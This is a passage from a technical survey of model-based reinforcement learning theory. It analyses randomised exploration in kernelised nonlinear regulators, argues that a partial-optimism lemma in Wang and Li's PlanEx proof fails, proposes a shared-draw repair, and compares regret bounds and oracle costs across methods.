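To bound it, let $\underline V$ be the lowest planned value that any noise vectors up to some maximum size could produce. Imagine a second, independent draw of the noise, with planned value $\tilde V'$. Since $\tilde V'-\underline V$ is never negative, its overall average is at least $p$ times its average over the optimistic draws, where $p$ is the probability of such a draw. In an optimistic draw, $\tilde V'$ is at least $V^{\pi^*}$. Therefore

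$$V^{\pi^*}-\underline V\le\frac1p\,\mathbb E\bigl[\tilde V'-\underline V\bigr].$$

The second draw has the same distribution as the real one, so $\tilde V^k$ can replace $\tilde V'$ in the average. Because $\pi^k$ is also available to a planner with the lowest noise, the gap between $\tilde V^k$ and $\underline V$ is at most the difference between the value of $\pi^k$ under the real draw and its value under the lowest noise. That difference again depends only on the uncertainty along the path of $\pi^k$. So the error about the optimal policy is at most $1/p\approx6.3$ times a quantity that shrinks as the agent collects data.

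In the two-route example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.31, twice the standard error, gives a planned value of at least the true optimum of 0.7 with a probability of 17 per cent. The planned value is never below the safe route's 0.5 and exceeds it by 0.08 on average, so the inequality becomes $0.7-0.5=0.2\le0.08/0.17\approx0.48$. With a standard deviation of 0.155, the plan is optimistic less than 3 per cent of the time and the multiplier $1/p$ is about 38, but the agent still tries the risky route in 26 per cent of the episodes. Partial optimism is therefore sufficient, but it can require more noise than the agent needs in practice.

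The argument needs a cap on the size of the noise vectors, and the one in Wang and Li's proof is too low. They assume that $\xi_h^\top\Lambda_k\xi_h$ stays below $2\tau_k^2\log(K^2H)$ with high probability. But this quantity is $\tau_k^2$ times the sum of the squares of $d_\phi$ standard Gaussian draws, so its average is $d_\phi\tau_k^2$. With 100 features, 30 steps and 1,000 episodes, the cap is about $34\tau_k^2$ and the average is $100\tau_k^2$, so the assumption almost never holds. A valid cap grows with $d_\phi$ and adds a factor of about $\sqrt{d_\phi}$ to the regret bound, which brings the total power of the dimension to 2, as in the bound of Zanette and colleagues.

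### From one trajectory to the average

The repair above makes the bound larger but leaves the argument intact. A more serious difficulty lies in the proof of partial optimism itself. Wang and Li apply the simulation lemma to the optimal policy in the fitted model and get

$$\tilde V^k-V^{\pi^*}\ge\hat{\mathbb E}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^H\Bigl(\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\xi_h-\frac{H\sqrt{\beta_k}}{\sigma}\,u_k(s_h,a_h)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

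where the average is over trajectories of $\pi^*$ in the fitted model. Clipping the rewards at zero only raises the left-hand side. Along any one trajectory, the total noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau_k\sqrt{\sum_hu_k^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the choice of $\tau_k$, this is at least $H\sqrt{\beta_k}/\sigma$ times $\sum_hu_k$. The noise along that trajectory therefore covers the model error with a probability of at least 0.16.

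So far the argument is sound. The proof then averages over trajectories and keeps the probability of 0.16. This does not follow, because different trajectories may need different draws.

A small change to the two routes shows the problem. The risky route now leads to a left or a right door, each with probability one half. Behind the door the next state is the number $w\phi+\epsilon$, where $\phi$ is $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right, $w$ is unknown and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The agent gets through if the number is positive on the left or negative on the right. Its chance of getting through is the same at both doors and rises with $w$. The chance is 0.7 for the true value $w=0.52$ and 0.4 for an estimate of $-0.25$, as in the original example. Both routes also give a sure reward of 1 at the second step, which keeps the noisy rewards above zero. The agent knows everything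 except $w$. This is a KNR, with a second state coordinate to record the door.

PlanEx adds the noise $\phi\,\xi$, which is $+\xi$ at the left door and $-\xi$ at the right door. The noise averages to zero over the two doors for every draw, so the planned value, excluding the sure reward of 1, is always 0.4 for the risky route and 0.5 for the safe route. PlanEx therefore stays on the safe route, as the greedy agent does. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it covers the error of 0.3 at the left door in 16 per cent of episodes and at the right door in another 16 per cent, but never at both doors in the same episode.

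If $\xi$ is larger than 1, clipping keeps the reward at the right door at zero instead of letting it go negative, which raises the average. But the risky route looks better than the safe one only if $\xi$ exceeds 1.2 in size, which happens about once in 16,000 episodes.

The noise that Wang and Li prescribe starts above 0.3, so in a real run clipping would produce some exploration early on. But the noise shrinks, and by the time its standard deviation at the doors has fallen to 0.25, the fitted value may still be about 0.02 too low, and the plan is optimistic in fewer than one episode in 10,000. If the safe route's value lies inside that gap, the agent abandons the better route. The lemma on partial optimism is therefore false as stated, and the regret bound has no proof. The example does not show that PlanEx explores badly in typical problems, where features rarely cancel so exactly.

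### Why the argument works for linear problems

Wang and Li credit the idea behind this lemma to Russo and to Zanette and colleagues. The same cancellation is harmless in the linear problems that Zanette and colleagues study. There, the error in the average value of the next state is itself a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\eta_h$ for some vector $\eta_h$. Averaged over trajectories, the error becomes $\hat{\mathbb E}[\phi]^\top\eta_h$ and the noise becomes $\hat{\mathbb E}[\phi]^\top\xi_h$. If opposite features cancel the noise, they also cancel the error, so no error remains for the noise to cover.

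In a KNR, the predicted next state is linear in the features, but its value can be any function of the state. In the door example, a higher $w$ moves the next state up on the left and down on the right, and both moves help the agent. The errors in the next state therefore have opposite signs, but the errors in value have the same sign and add up.

Wang and Li's general theorem for calibrated models avoids the faulty step by making a stronger assumption. It assumes that, with at least a constant probability, the noise covers the model error on all trajectories at once. Their proof uses this assumption correctly. But they check only one trajectory at a time when they check whether the assumption holds for Gaussian noise and for noise equal to plus or minus a fixed multiple of the uncertainty.

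Independent draws do not meet the condition. If a step can lead to ten states, each with its own draw, the chance that all ten draws exceed one standard deviation is about one in a hundred million. It would be enough for their average to exceed it, but the probability of that is only 0.08 per cent. In a continuous environment with noise, a plan averages over infinitely many states. The noise levels in the two examples are also too small by a factor of at least $H$, though a larger scale would fix that.

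### A single draw meets the condition

The shared draw of SSR provides a remedy. Let the agent draw one standard Gaussian number $z_k$ per episode and plan with the reward

$$r(s,a)+H\beta\,z_k\,u_k(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ is the calibration factor. If $z_k$ is at least 1, which has a probability of 0.16, the added reward is at least $H\beta u_k(s,a)$ at every state and action. The total then covers the model error on every trajectory at once, so it also covers the average over any mixture of trajectories. This is exactly the condition of the general theorem.

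The theorem also requires the noise to stay within a moderate multiple of $u_k$ everywhere. The shared draw also satisfies this condition, because with high probability no $|z_k|$ over $K$ episodes is much larger than $\sqrt{2\log K}$. The theorem therefore gives regret that grows like $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors, as long as the model is calibrated and the sum of its squared uncertainties grows slowly.

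In the example with the doors, the noise is now $+z_k$ times the uncertainty on both sides. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent takes the risky route whenever the noise exceeds 0.1, which happens in 37 per cent of episodes.

For the KNR, the weight can be $H\sqrt{\beta_k}/\sigma$. This is smaller than PlanEx's $\tau_k$ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, because noise with the same sign at every step does not cancel over time either. A single number also needs no cap that grows with $d_\phi$. Following Wang and Li's proof with these changes gives regret of order

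$$(d_s+d_\phi)^{3/2}\,H^2\sqrt K$$

up to logarithms, if $d_s+d_\phi$ is at least $H$. The power of the dimension is the one that Wang and Li state, and the power of the horizon is lower. The bound is still larger than LC3's by a factor of about $\sqrt{(d_s+d_\phi)H}$.

The shared draw is also simpler to program. With independent noise at every state of a continuous environment, the program would have to store a value for each state the planner visits, because the reward must stay fixed during planning. The shared draw needs only one number per episode and works with any uncertainty estimate, including ensemble disagreement, although the guarantee then depends on calibration that ensembles lack.

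The drawback is that the method comes very close to a bonus. With one shared draw, the agent either adds a bonus everywhere or subtracts one everywhere. Wang and Li argue for random noise over bonuses because it is centred on the true reward and so distorts it less. At the weights that the theory requires, however, uncertainty outweighs the reward for a long time, so the agent explores almost exclusively in about half of the episodes and avoids everything uncertain in the other half. Like a bonus, the method also draws the agent towards uncertainty that is irrelevant to the task.

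### Multinomial logistic models

Taking the largest of several draws also prevents the cancellation. In the door example, suppose the agent draws ten values of $\xi$ and uses the most favourable one at each door. The left door gets the highest draw and the right door gets minus the lowest, so the average of the two is half the range of the ten draws. This average is never negative, and it exceeds one standard deviation 92 per cent of the time.

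The largest of ten standard Gaussian draws has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Suppose the noise at each state and action is the largest of ten Gaussian draws, each with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the bonus that the agent needs there. When this noise is added up over the steps and averaged over any mixture of trajectories, its mean is 1.54 times the total bonus needed and its standard deviation is at most 0.59 times that total. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, the noise covers the model error in at least 45 per cent of the episodes. The noise does not have to grow with $H$ or with the number of states.

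Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, use this approach for another nonlinear family. Their model gives the probability of a next state as

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\varphi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h\bigr)}{\sum_{\tilde s}\exp\bigl(\varphi(s,a,\tilde s)^\top\theta_h\bigr)},$$

with known features $\varphi$, an unknown vector $\theta_h$ for each step, and a sum over the states that are reachable from $(s,a)$. The formula always gives valid probabilities, which a linear model does not guarantee. Their algorithm, RRL-MNL, fits $\theta_h$, draws a number $M$ of Gaussian vectors for each step and adds the largest of the $M$ resulting noise terms to the planned value at each state and action. With $M$ of order $\log H$, they prove that the plan is optimistic with a probability of at least 0.08. They point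 out that Ishfaq and colleagues had assumed such a property instead of proving it.

The regret of RRL-MNL is of order $\kappa^{-1}d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest possible product of two next-state probabilities. The factor $1/\kappa$ can be exponentially large in the number of reachable states. In the bound for a refined version, ORRL-MNL, this factor appears only in a term that does not grow with $T$. An optimistic counterpart, UCRL-MNL+, has the same bound as ORRL-MNL but with $d$ in place of $d^{3/2}$, so the randomised algorithm's bound is again larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

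Cho and colleagues tested the algorithms on RiverSwim, a chain of states where the agent must move against a current to reach the large reward at the far end. For 1,000 episodes, RRL-MNL took 20 seconds and an earlier optimistic algorithm, UCRL-MNL, took 4,302. But UCRL-MNL+, which is also optimistic, took 70 seconds, slightly less than the 76 of ORRL-MNL. Most of the difference in speed therefore comes from how the earlier algorithm computes its updates and its bonus rather than from optimism.

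More recent work on these models has gone back to optimism. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) plans with the most favourable $\theta$ in a confidence set, choosing $\theta$ separately for each state-action pair, as extended value iteration does.

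## Regret and computation side by side

A regret bound measures lost reward but not the time the agent takes to compute its next policy. That time is hard to compare across methods because they all have to plan, and planning can be NP-hard even in a single known model. Theorists therefore treat the hard steps as oracles, count how often the agent calls them, and examine what problem each call has to solve.

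### Counting calls

Besides the planning oracle, many analyses assume an estimation oracle, which fits a model to data. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it is provably correct and its computation outside the oracle calls is fast. They count each call as taking time proportional to the length of its input.

Calling an algorithm oracle-efficient means little unless the oracle is specified, because an oracle that returned an algorithm's final output would make any algorithm oracle-efficient. LC3, the optimistic planner for the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR), and PlanEx, which plans with randomised rewards, each call their oracle once per episode, but LC3's oracle has to search over policies and models together, while PlanEx's plans in a single model. The rest of their work is mostly linear algebra. With 100 features,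 updating the inverse of $\Lambda_k$ after one transition takes on the order of 10,000 operations.

### Which oracles an agent cannot do without

In online optimisation, where an agent picks a point in each round and then learns that point's loss, the right oracle is fairly obviously one that solves the offline problem. Rohatgi and Foster explain that any online algorithm has to solve the offline problem as a special case, so assuming such an oracle adds no computational requirement.

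The same reasoning applies to planning in the KNR. If a fast algorithm's average loss shrank to zero in every KNR, one could plan in a KNR with a known matrix by running the algorithm in simulation and picking one of its policies at random. That policy would be nearly optimal on average, so learning is computationally at least as hard as ordinary approximate planning. PC-MLP, which adds a reward bonus, learns the KNR from polynomially many samples with an ordinary planning oracle. Ordinary planning is therefore both necessary and sufficient, up to approximation error. LC3's stronger oracle gives a better regret bound but is not needed for learning.

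Estimation is easy in the KNR because it is ridge regression on known features. It becomes the hard part when the agent sees camera images and the features are unknown. Rohatgi and Foster study this case in Block MDPs, environments with a few hidden states where the correct decoder recovers the hidden state from each image. The agent knows a class $\Phi$ of possible decoders that contains the correct one, $\phi^*$. It must explore without a reward and find, for every hidden state and step, a policy that reaches the state at that step with nearly the highest possible probability.

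They compare two regression problems as oracles:

- In one-context regression, each image $x$ has a random label whose average is $f(\phi^*(x))$ for an unknown function $f$. The task is to predict this average for new images. Value functions have this form.
- In two-context regression, each label belongs to a pair of images and has the average $f(\phi^*(x_1),\phi^*(x_2))$. Predictions about transitions have this form.

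To see how the second problem captures dynamics, suppose the agent collects pairs of consecutive images that follow the same action. In half of the pairs it replaces the second image with one from another episode, and it then learns to tell which pairs are real. For hidden states $s$ and $s'$, the probability that a pair is real is

$$\frac{P(s'\mid s)}{P(s'\mid s)+\rho(s')},$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ among the replacement images. The chance of seeing one particular image in state $s'$ appears in every term and cancels, so only the hidden states matter.

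Earlier work had proved that one-context regression is necessary for exploration in Block MDPs but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, not sufficient. Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is both necessary and sufficient, under a mild condition on $\Phi$. To prove it sufficient, they simplify an existing exploration algorithm, HOMER, until two-context regression is the only oracle it needs. To prove it necessary, they turn a regression problem into a simulated environment, run an exploration algorithm in it, and combine the resulting policies into a predictor.

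If the agent can return to any image it has seen and try another action, as it can in a simulator, one-context regression becomes sufficient and is nearly necessary. A simulator can therefore save computation as well as data. Rohatgi and Foster also give cryptographic evidence that, even with resets, the counterpart of one-context regression is insufficient for low-rank MDPs, a more general class that includes Block MDPs.

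### Putting the bounds in the same units

In papers on the KNR, $T$ is the number of episodes (Kakade and colleagues), the total number of steps (Flynn and colleagues) or the length of one episode (Sukhija and colleagues). Here $K$ is again the number of episodes, $H$ is the number of steps in each, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

Converting steps to episodes changes some comparisons. Flynn and colleagues' bound for posterior sampling, $H\sqrt{\gamma T}$, grows with $H$ at the same rate as LC3's, which contains $\sqrt{H^3T}$, because their $T$ counts steps while LC3's counts episodes. Substituting $T = KH$ turns their bound into $H^{3/2}\sqrt{\gamma K}$. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (2020) gives a Bayesian bound of $H^{3/2}d_\phi\sqrt T$, where $T$ also counts steps. Over $K$ episodes this is $H^2d_\phi\sqrt K$, which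 grows faster with $H$ than LC3's bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

Some differences remain after conversion:

- **Features.** PlanEx's bound is for features of length at most $1/\sqrt H$. According to Wang and Li, this scaling affects only the power of $H$.
- **Noise.** SOMBRL's bound, as Sukhija and colleagues state it, leaves out a factor of $(1+\sqrt{d_s})^2/\sigma^2$ from the square of the bonus weight. With two state coordinates and $\sigma=0.1$, this factor is about 580. LC3's bound depends on $\sigma$ only through a logarithm.
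- **Probability.** The bounds for LC3 and PlanEx concern expected regret, while those for H-UCRL and SOMBRL hold with high probability. Wagenmaker and colleagues modify LC3's proof slightly to obtain a high-probability bound, assuming a limit on the total cost of every trajectory.
- **Information gain.** Where Flynn and colleagues use the average information gain, the other bounds use the maximum, which never grows more slowly. With $d_\phi$ bounded features, both are at most of order $d_\phi$, up to logarithms.

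The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise level. In it, $d$ is $d_\phi+d_s$, $\gamma$ is the information gain, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how smooth the model and the dynamics are. All the methods assume that the features or the kernel suit the real dynamics.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Bound | Problem solved each episode | Uncertainty estimate | Did the experiments use the analysed algorithm? |
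|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC3 | KNR; $d\ge H$ for this form of the bound | Worst-case regret | $\sqrt{d_\phi d}\,H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | Joint search over policies and models | Ellipsoid around the fitted matrix | No, they used posterior sampling |
| H-UCRL | Calibrated Gaussian process; continuous dynamics, policies and rewards | Worst-case regret | $C^H\gamma^{(H+1)/2}H^2\sqrt K$ | One plan with $d_s$ extra controls | One number per state coordinate | No, they used neural ensembles |
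| SOMBRL | Dynamics smooth in the kernel's sense; Gaussian noise | Worst-case regret | $\gamma^{3/2}H^3\sqrt K$ | One plan with a reward bonus | One number per state coordinate | Partly, with a tuned bonus weight and mostly ensembles |
| PC-MLP | KNR | Final policy within $\epsilon$ of the best | $H^{18}d_\phi^3d_s^3/\epsilon^6$ samples | One plan with a reward bonus, after fresh sampling | Feature coverage of past policies | No, the model and the bonus used different features |
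| Posterior sampling | Dynamics drawn from the agent's Gaussian process prior | Bayesian regret | $\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\gamma}\,H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | One draw and one plan | Posterior over whole functions | Nearly, with 1,000 random features for the draw |
| PlanEx | KNR with known rewards | Worst-case regret, but the proof has a gap | $d^{3/2}H^{7/2}\sqrt K$ | One plan with random noise in the reward | The matrix $\Lambda_k$ | No experiments |

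### The algorithm in the proof and the algorithm in the experiment

Kakade and colleagues say they did not implement LC3 as analysed. Their agent samples a model from a posterior whose covariance they scale by a constant, then plans over a short horizon with a sampling-based planner. They conjecture that this variant has a Bayesian regret bound, but Song and Sun note that it is unclear whether the variant has a worst-case bound.

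This variant performed well, but its results provide little evidence about exploration. Among eleven algorithms tested on six standard control tasks, it ranked first on three, second on two, and seventh on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It also worked well without posterior sampling on the simpler tasks, so those tasks did not need deliberate exploration.

In a harder test, a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. Kakade and colleagues used features from the predictions of six physics simulators, each set up with different properties for the ball. The agent succeeded within ten attempts with these features, but made little progress with features from a neural network and none with random features. The exploration method was the same each time, so the difference in results came from the features.

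Different algorithms go by the name H-UCRL. Curi and colleagues analyse a planner that chooses the hallucinated control $\eta$ to maximise the total reward of the episode. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) compares its method with a simpler version, which draws several random values of $\eta$ at each imagined step and keeps the next state with the highest reward. If rewards are sparse, all the candidates usually have a reward of zero, and the choice among them is arbitrary. A random draw is also unlikely to push every state coordinate in the right direction. With 17 coordinates, as in Half-Cheetah, the chance is one in 131,072. A poor result for this version is therefore weak evidence against the planner that Curi and colleagues analyse.

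### One problem, seven bounds

A KNR with the dimensions of Kakade and colleagues' maze has 100 features, two state coordinates, one action coordinate and 30 steps per episode. The highest possible total reward is 30. A regret bound of $F\sqrt K$ guarantees an average loss of at most 3, a tenth of that maximum, after $(F/3)^2$ episodes. For LC3, $F=\sqrt{100\times102\times30^3}\approx16{,}600$, which gives 31 million episodes.

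The last two columns show how the number of episodes changes if the horizon or the number of features doubles, with the target still at a tenth of the maximum. PlanEx appears twice, once with the published bound and once with a single random draw per episode, a change that repairs the proof.

| Method | Episodes required | If $H$ doubles | If $d_\phi$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling (Bayesian) | 900,000 | × 2 | × 2 |
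| LC3 | 31 million | × 2 | × 4 |
| PlanEx with one shared draw | 96 billion | × 4 | × 8 |
| SOMBRL | 81 trillion | × 16 | × 8 |
| PlanEx as published | 2.6 quadrillion | × 32 | × 8 |
| PC-MLP | about $4\times10^{30}$ samples | × 4,096 | × 8 |
| H-UCRL | about $10^{67}$ | × $4\times10^{60}$ | × 2 billion |

All of these except PC-MLP have regret that grows like $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, but the published bound for PlanEx requires more than 80 million times as many episodes as the bound for LC3.

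Part of this gap comes from loose algebra in Wang and Li's proof, which produces a factor of $H^2(H+d)$ and then rounds it up to $H^3d$. If $d$ is at least $H$, as LC3's short form assumes, the same steps give a bound of order $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}\sqrt K$. This lowers the required number of episodes by a factor of 900, to 2.9 trillion, without any change to the algorithm.

Upper bounds on regret cannot rank methods, mainly because a better proof can lower the bound while the agent behaves exactly as before. Proving that LC3 explores better than SOMBRL, for example, would require showing that SOMBRL's regret in some problem exceeds LC3's upper bound. None of the work on these methods does so.

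Lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm show how much a better proof or algorithm could still gain. Kakade and colleagues note that LC3's dependence on the dimension matches a known lower bound for linear bandits. Based on results for finite problems, they expect that no algorithm can have regret below the order of $H\sqrt K$ when the dimension is fixed. If so, LC3's bound is at most a factor of $\sqrt H$ too large in its dependence on the horizon, or about 5.5 with 30 steps. Nobody has yet proved a sharp lower bound for the KNR.

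The ranking of methods also depends on the class of problems. For linear-quadratic control with $d$ state and $d$ action coordinates, Kakade and colleagues' bound grows like $d^2$, whereas the best possible regret grows like $d^{3/2}$. Greedy control with added noise reaches the $d^{3/2}$ rate, although it performs poorly on the two routes.

Posterior sampling has the smallest number in the table partly because its bound is only Bayesian. The bound also has a smaller factor under the square root, 3 for the state and action coordinates, compared with 102 for the features and state coordinates in LC3's bound.

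Experimental results do not match the ranking of the regret bounds either. H-UCRL's bound is about 60 orders of magnitude larger than posterior sampling's, yet H-UCRL explored better in Curi and colleagues' simulations. Those simulations used neural ensembles, which neither bound covers.

### Planning less often

The methods in the table plan at least once per episode, which takes a lot of computation if each plan means training a policy network inside the model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives an algorithm that plans less often. For finite problems, it has regret of order $\sqrt K$ with only about $H\log\log K$ calls to an estimation oracle and the same number to a planning oracle. If the agent does not know $K$ in advance, it needs about $H\log K$ calls to each.

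The double logarithm comes from planning in epochs of rapidly growing length. Suppose the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, as Hu and colleagues assume, and a policy computed from $n$ episodes of data loses about $1/\sqrt n$ per episode. With $K=1{,}000{,}000$ episodes, the agent could replan after episodes 1,000, 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000. In the second epoch it runs about 31,000 episodes with a policy based on 1,000, and loses about $31{,}000/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx1{,}000$. In each of the other epochs it loses at most about $1{,}000=\sqrt K$. Five epochs are therefore enough for a million episodes, and squaring the number of episodes adds only one more.

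The factor $H$ appears because the algorithm divides each epoch into $H$ segments and refits the model in each. Ignoring constants, 20 steps per episode means about 100 calls to each oracle, or about 400 if $K$ is unknown.

Hu and colleagues also use an estimation oracle that is easier to build than the one in many earlier algorithms. An online estimation oracle has to predict well on data that the agent chooses as it learns, and nobody knows how to construct one for many complex model classes, including deep networks. An offline oracle needs only independent samples from a fixed distribution. They provide such samples by fixing a mixture of policies for each segment and drawing a policy from it independently in every episode. With a finite class $\mathcal M$ of models, maximum likelihood has a squared error of order $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$ after $n$ episodes.

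Hu and colleagues compare their result with these earlier algorithms:

| Algorithm | Problems | Regret | Estimation calls | Planning calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, 2021 | General | $\sqrt K$ | $K$, online | $K$ |
| Levy and Mansour, 2023 | Finite | $K^{3/4}$ | $K$, offline | $K$ |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | Linear | $\sqrt K$ | $K$, offline | $K$ |
| Qian and colleagues, 2024 | Finite | $\sqrt K$ | $H\log\log K$, offline | $HS^2A\log\log K$ |
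| Hu and colleagues | Finite | $\sqrt K$ | $H\log\log K$, offline | $H\log\log K$ |
| Hu and colleagues | Linear | $K^{3/4}$ | $H\log\log K$, offline | $H\log\log K$ |

With ten states and four actions, the factor $S^2A$ in the 2024 algorithm of Qian and colleagues raises the 100 planning calls to 40,000. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it raises them to a billion, a thousand times the number of episodes.

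For linear problems with infinitely many states, making fewer oracle calls reduces the reward earned. Regret of order $K^{3/4}$ means the average loss per episode shrinks like $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times at the $\sqrt K$ rate. Deng and colleagues' algorithm keeps the $\sqrt K$ rate but calls both oracles in every episode.

The calls also differ in difficulty. Hu and colleagues' planning oracle maximises the estimated value plus a regularising term, a log-barrier in finite problems and a log-determinant in linear ones. The log-barrier makes the agent explore because it falls steeply when a policy would visit some state-action pair very rarely. It depends on the logarithm of how often the policy visits each pair, so it is not a sum of per-step rewards, and dynamic programming cannot maximise it directly. One way to maximise the objective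 is to plan repeatedly with an ordinary reward, recomputing that reward after each plan, so a single call to this oracle may require many calls to an ordinary planner.

### Replanning only after learning something

The KNR allows a simpler saving, which algorithms for linear-quadratic control already use. The agent keeps its policy until the determinant of $\Lambda_k$ has doubled since the last plan. Until then, the uncertainty in the old plan is at most $\sqrt2$ times the current one at every state and action, so LC3's regret bound grows only by about that factor. With 100 features of length at most 1, $\lambda=1$, 30 steps and a million episodes, the determinant can double at most

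$$100\,\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{30\times10^6}{100}\Bigr)\approx1{,}800$$

times. The agent therefore plans about 1,800 times instead of a million. The saving also applies to optimistic agents that use a reward bonus.

Waiting for the determinant to double before replanning does not carry over to randomised methods. In the two-route example, once an agent that samples from its posterior draws a model that favours the safe route, the determinant never doubles, so the agent never draws another model. An optimistic agent can safely wait for new data, because it leaves the risky route only when the safe one looks better even under its most favourable model of the risky one.

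A fixed schedule of epochs does not solve the problem either. One draw in each of five epochs has the same weakness as an ensemble of five networks, and in 20 per cent of runs the agent would never try the risky route. Randomised methods need frequent new draws to explore, so they need the planning calls that an optimistic agent can skip.
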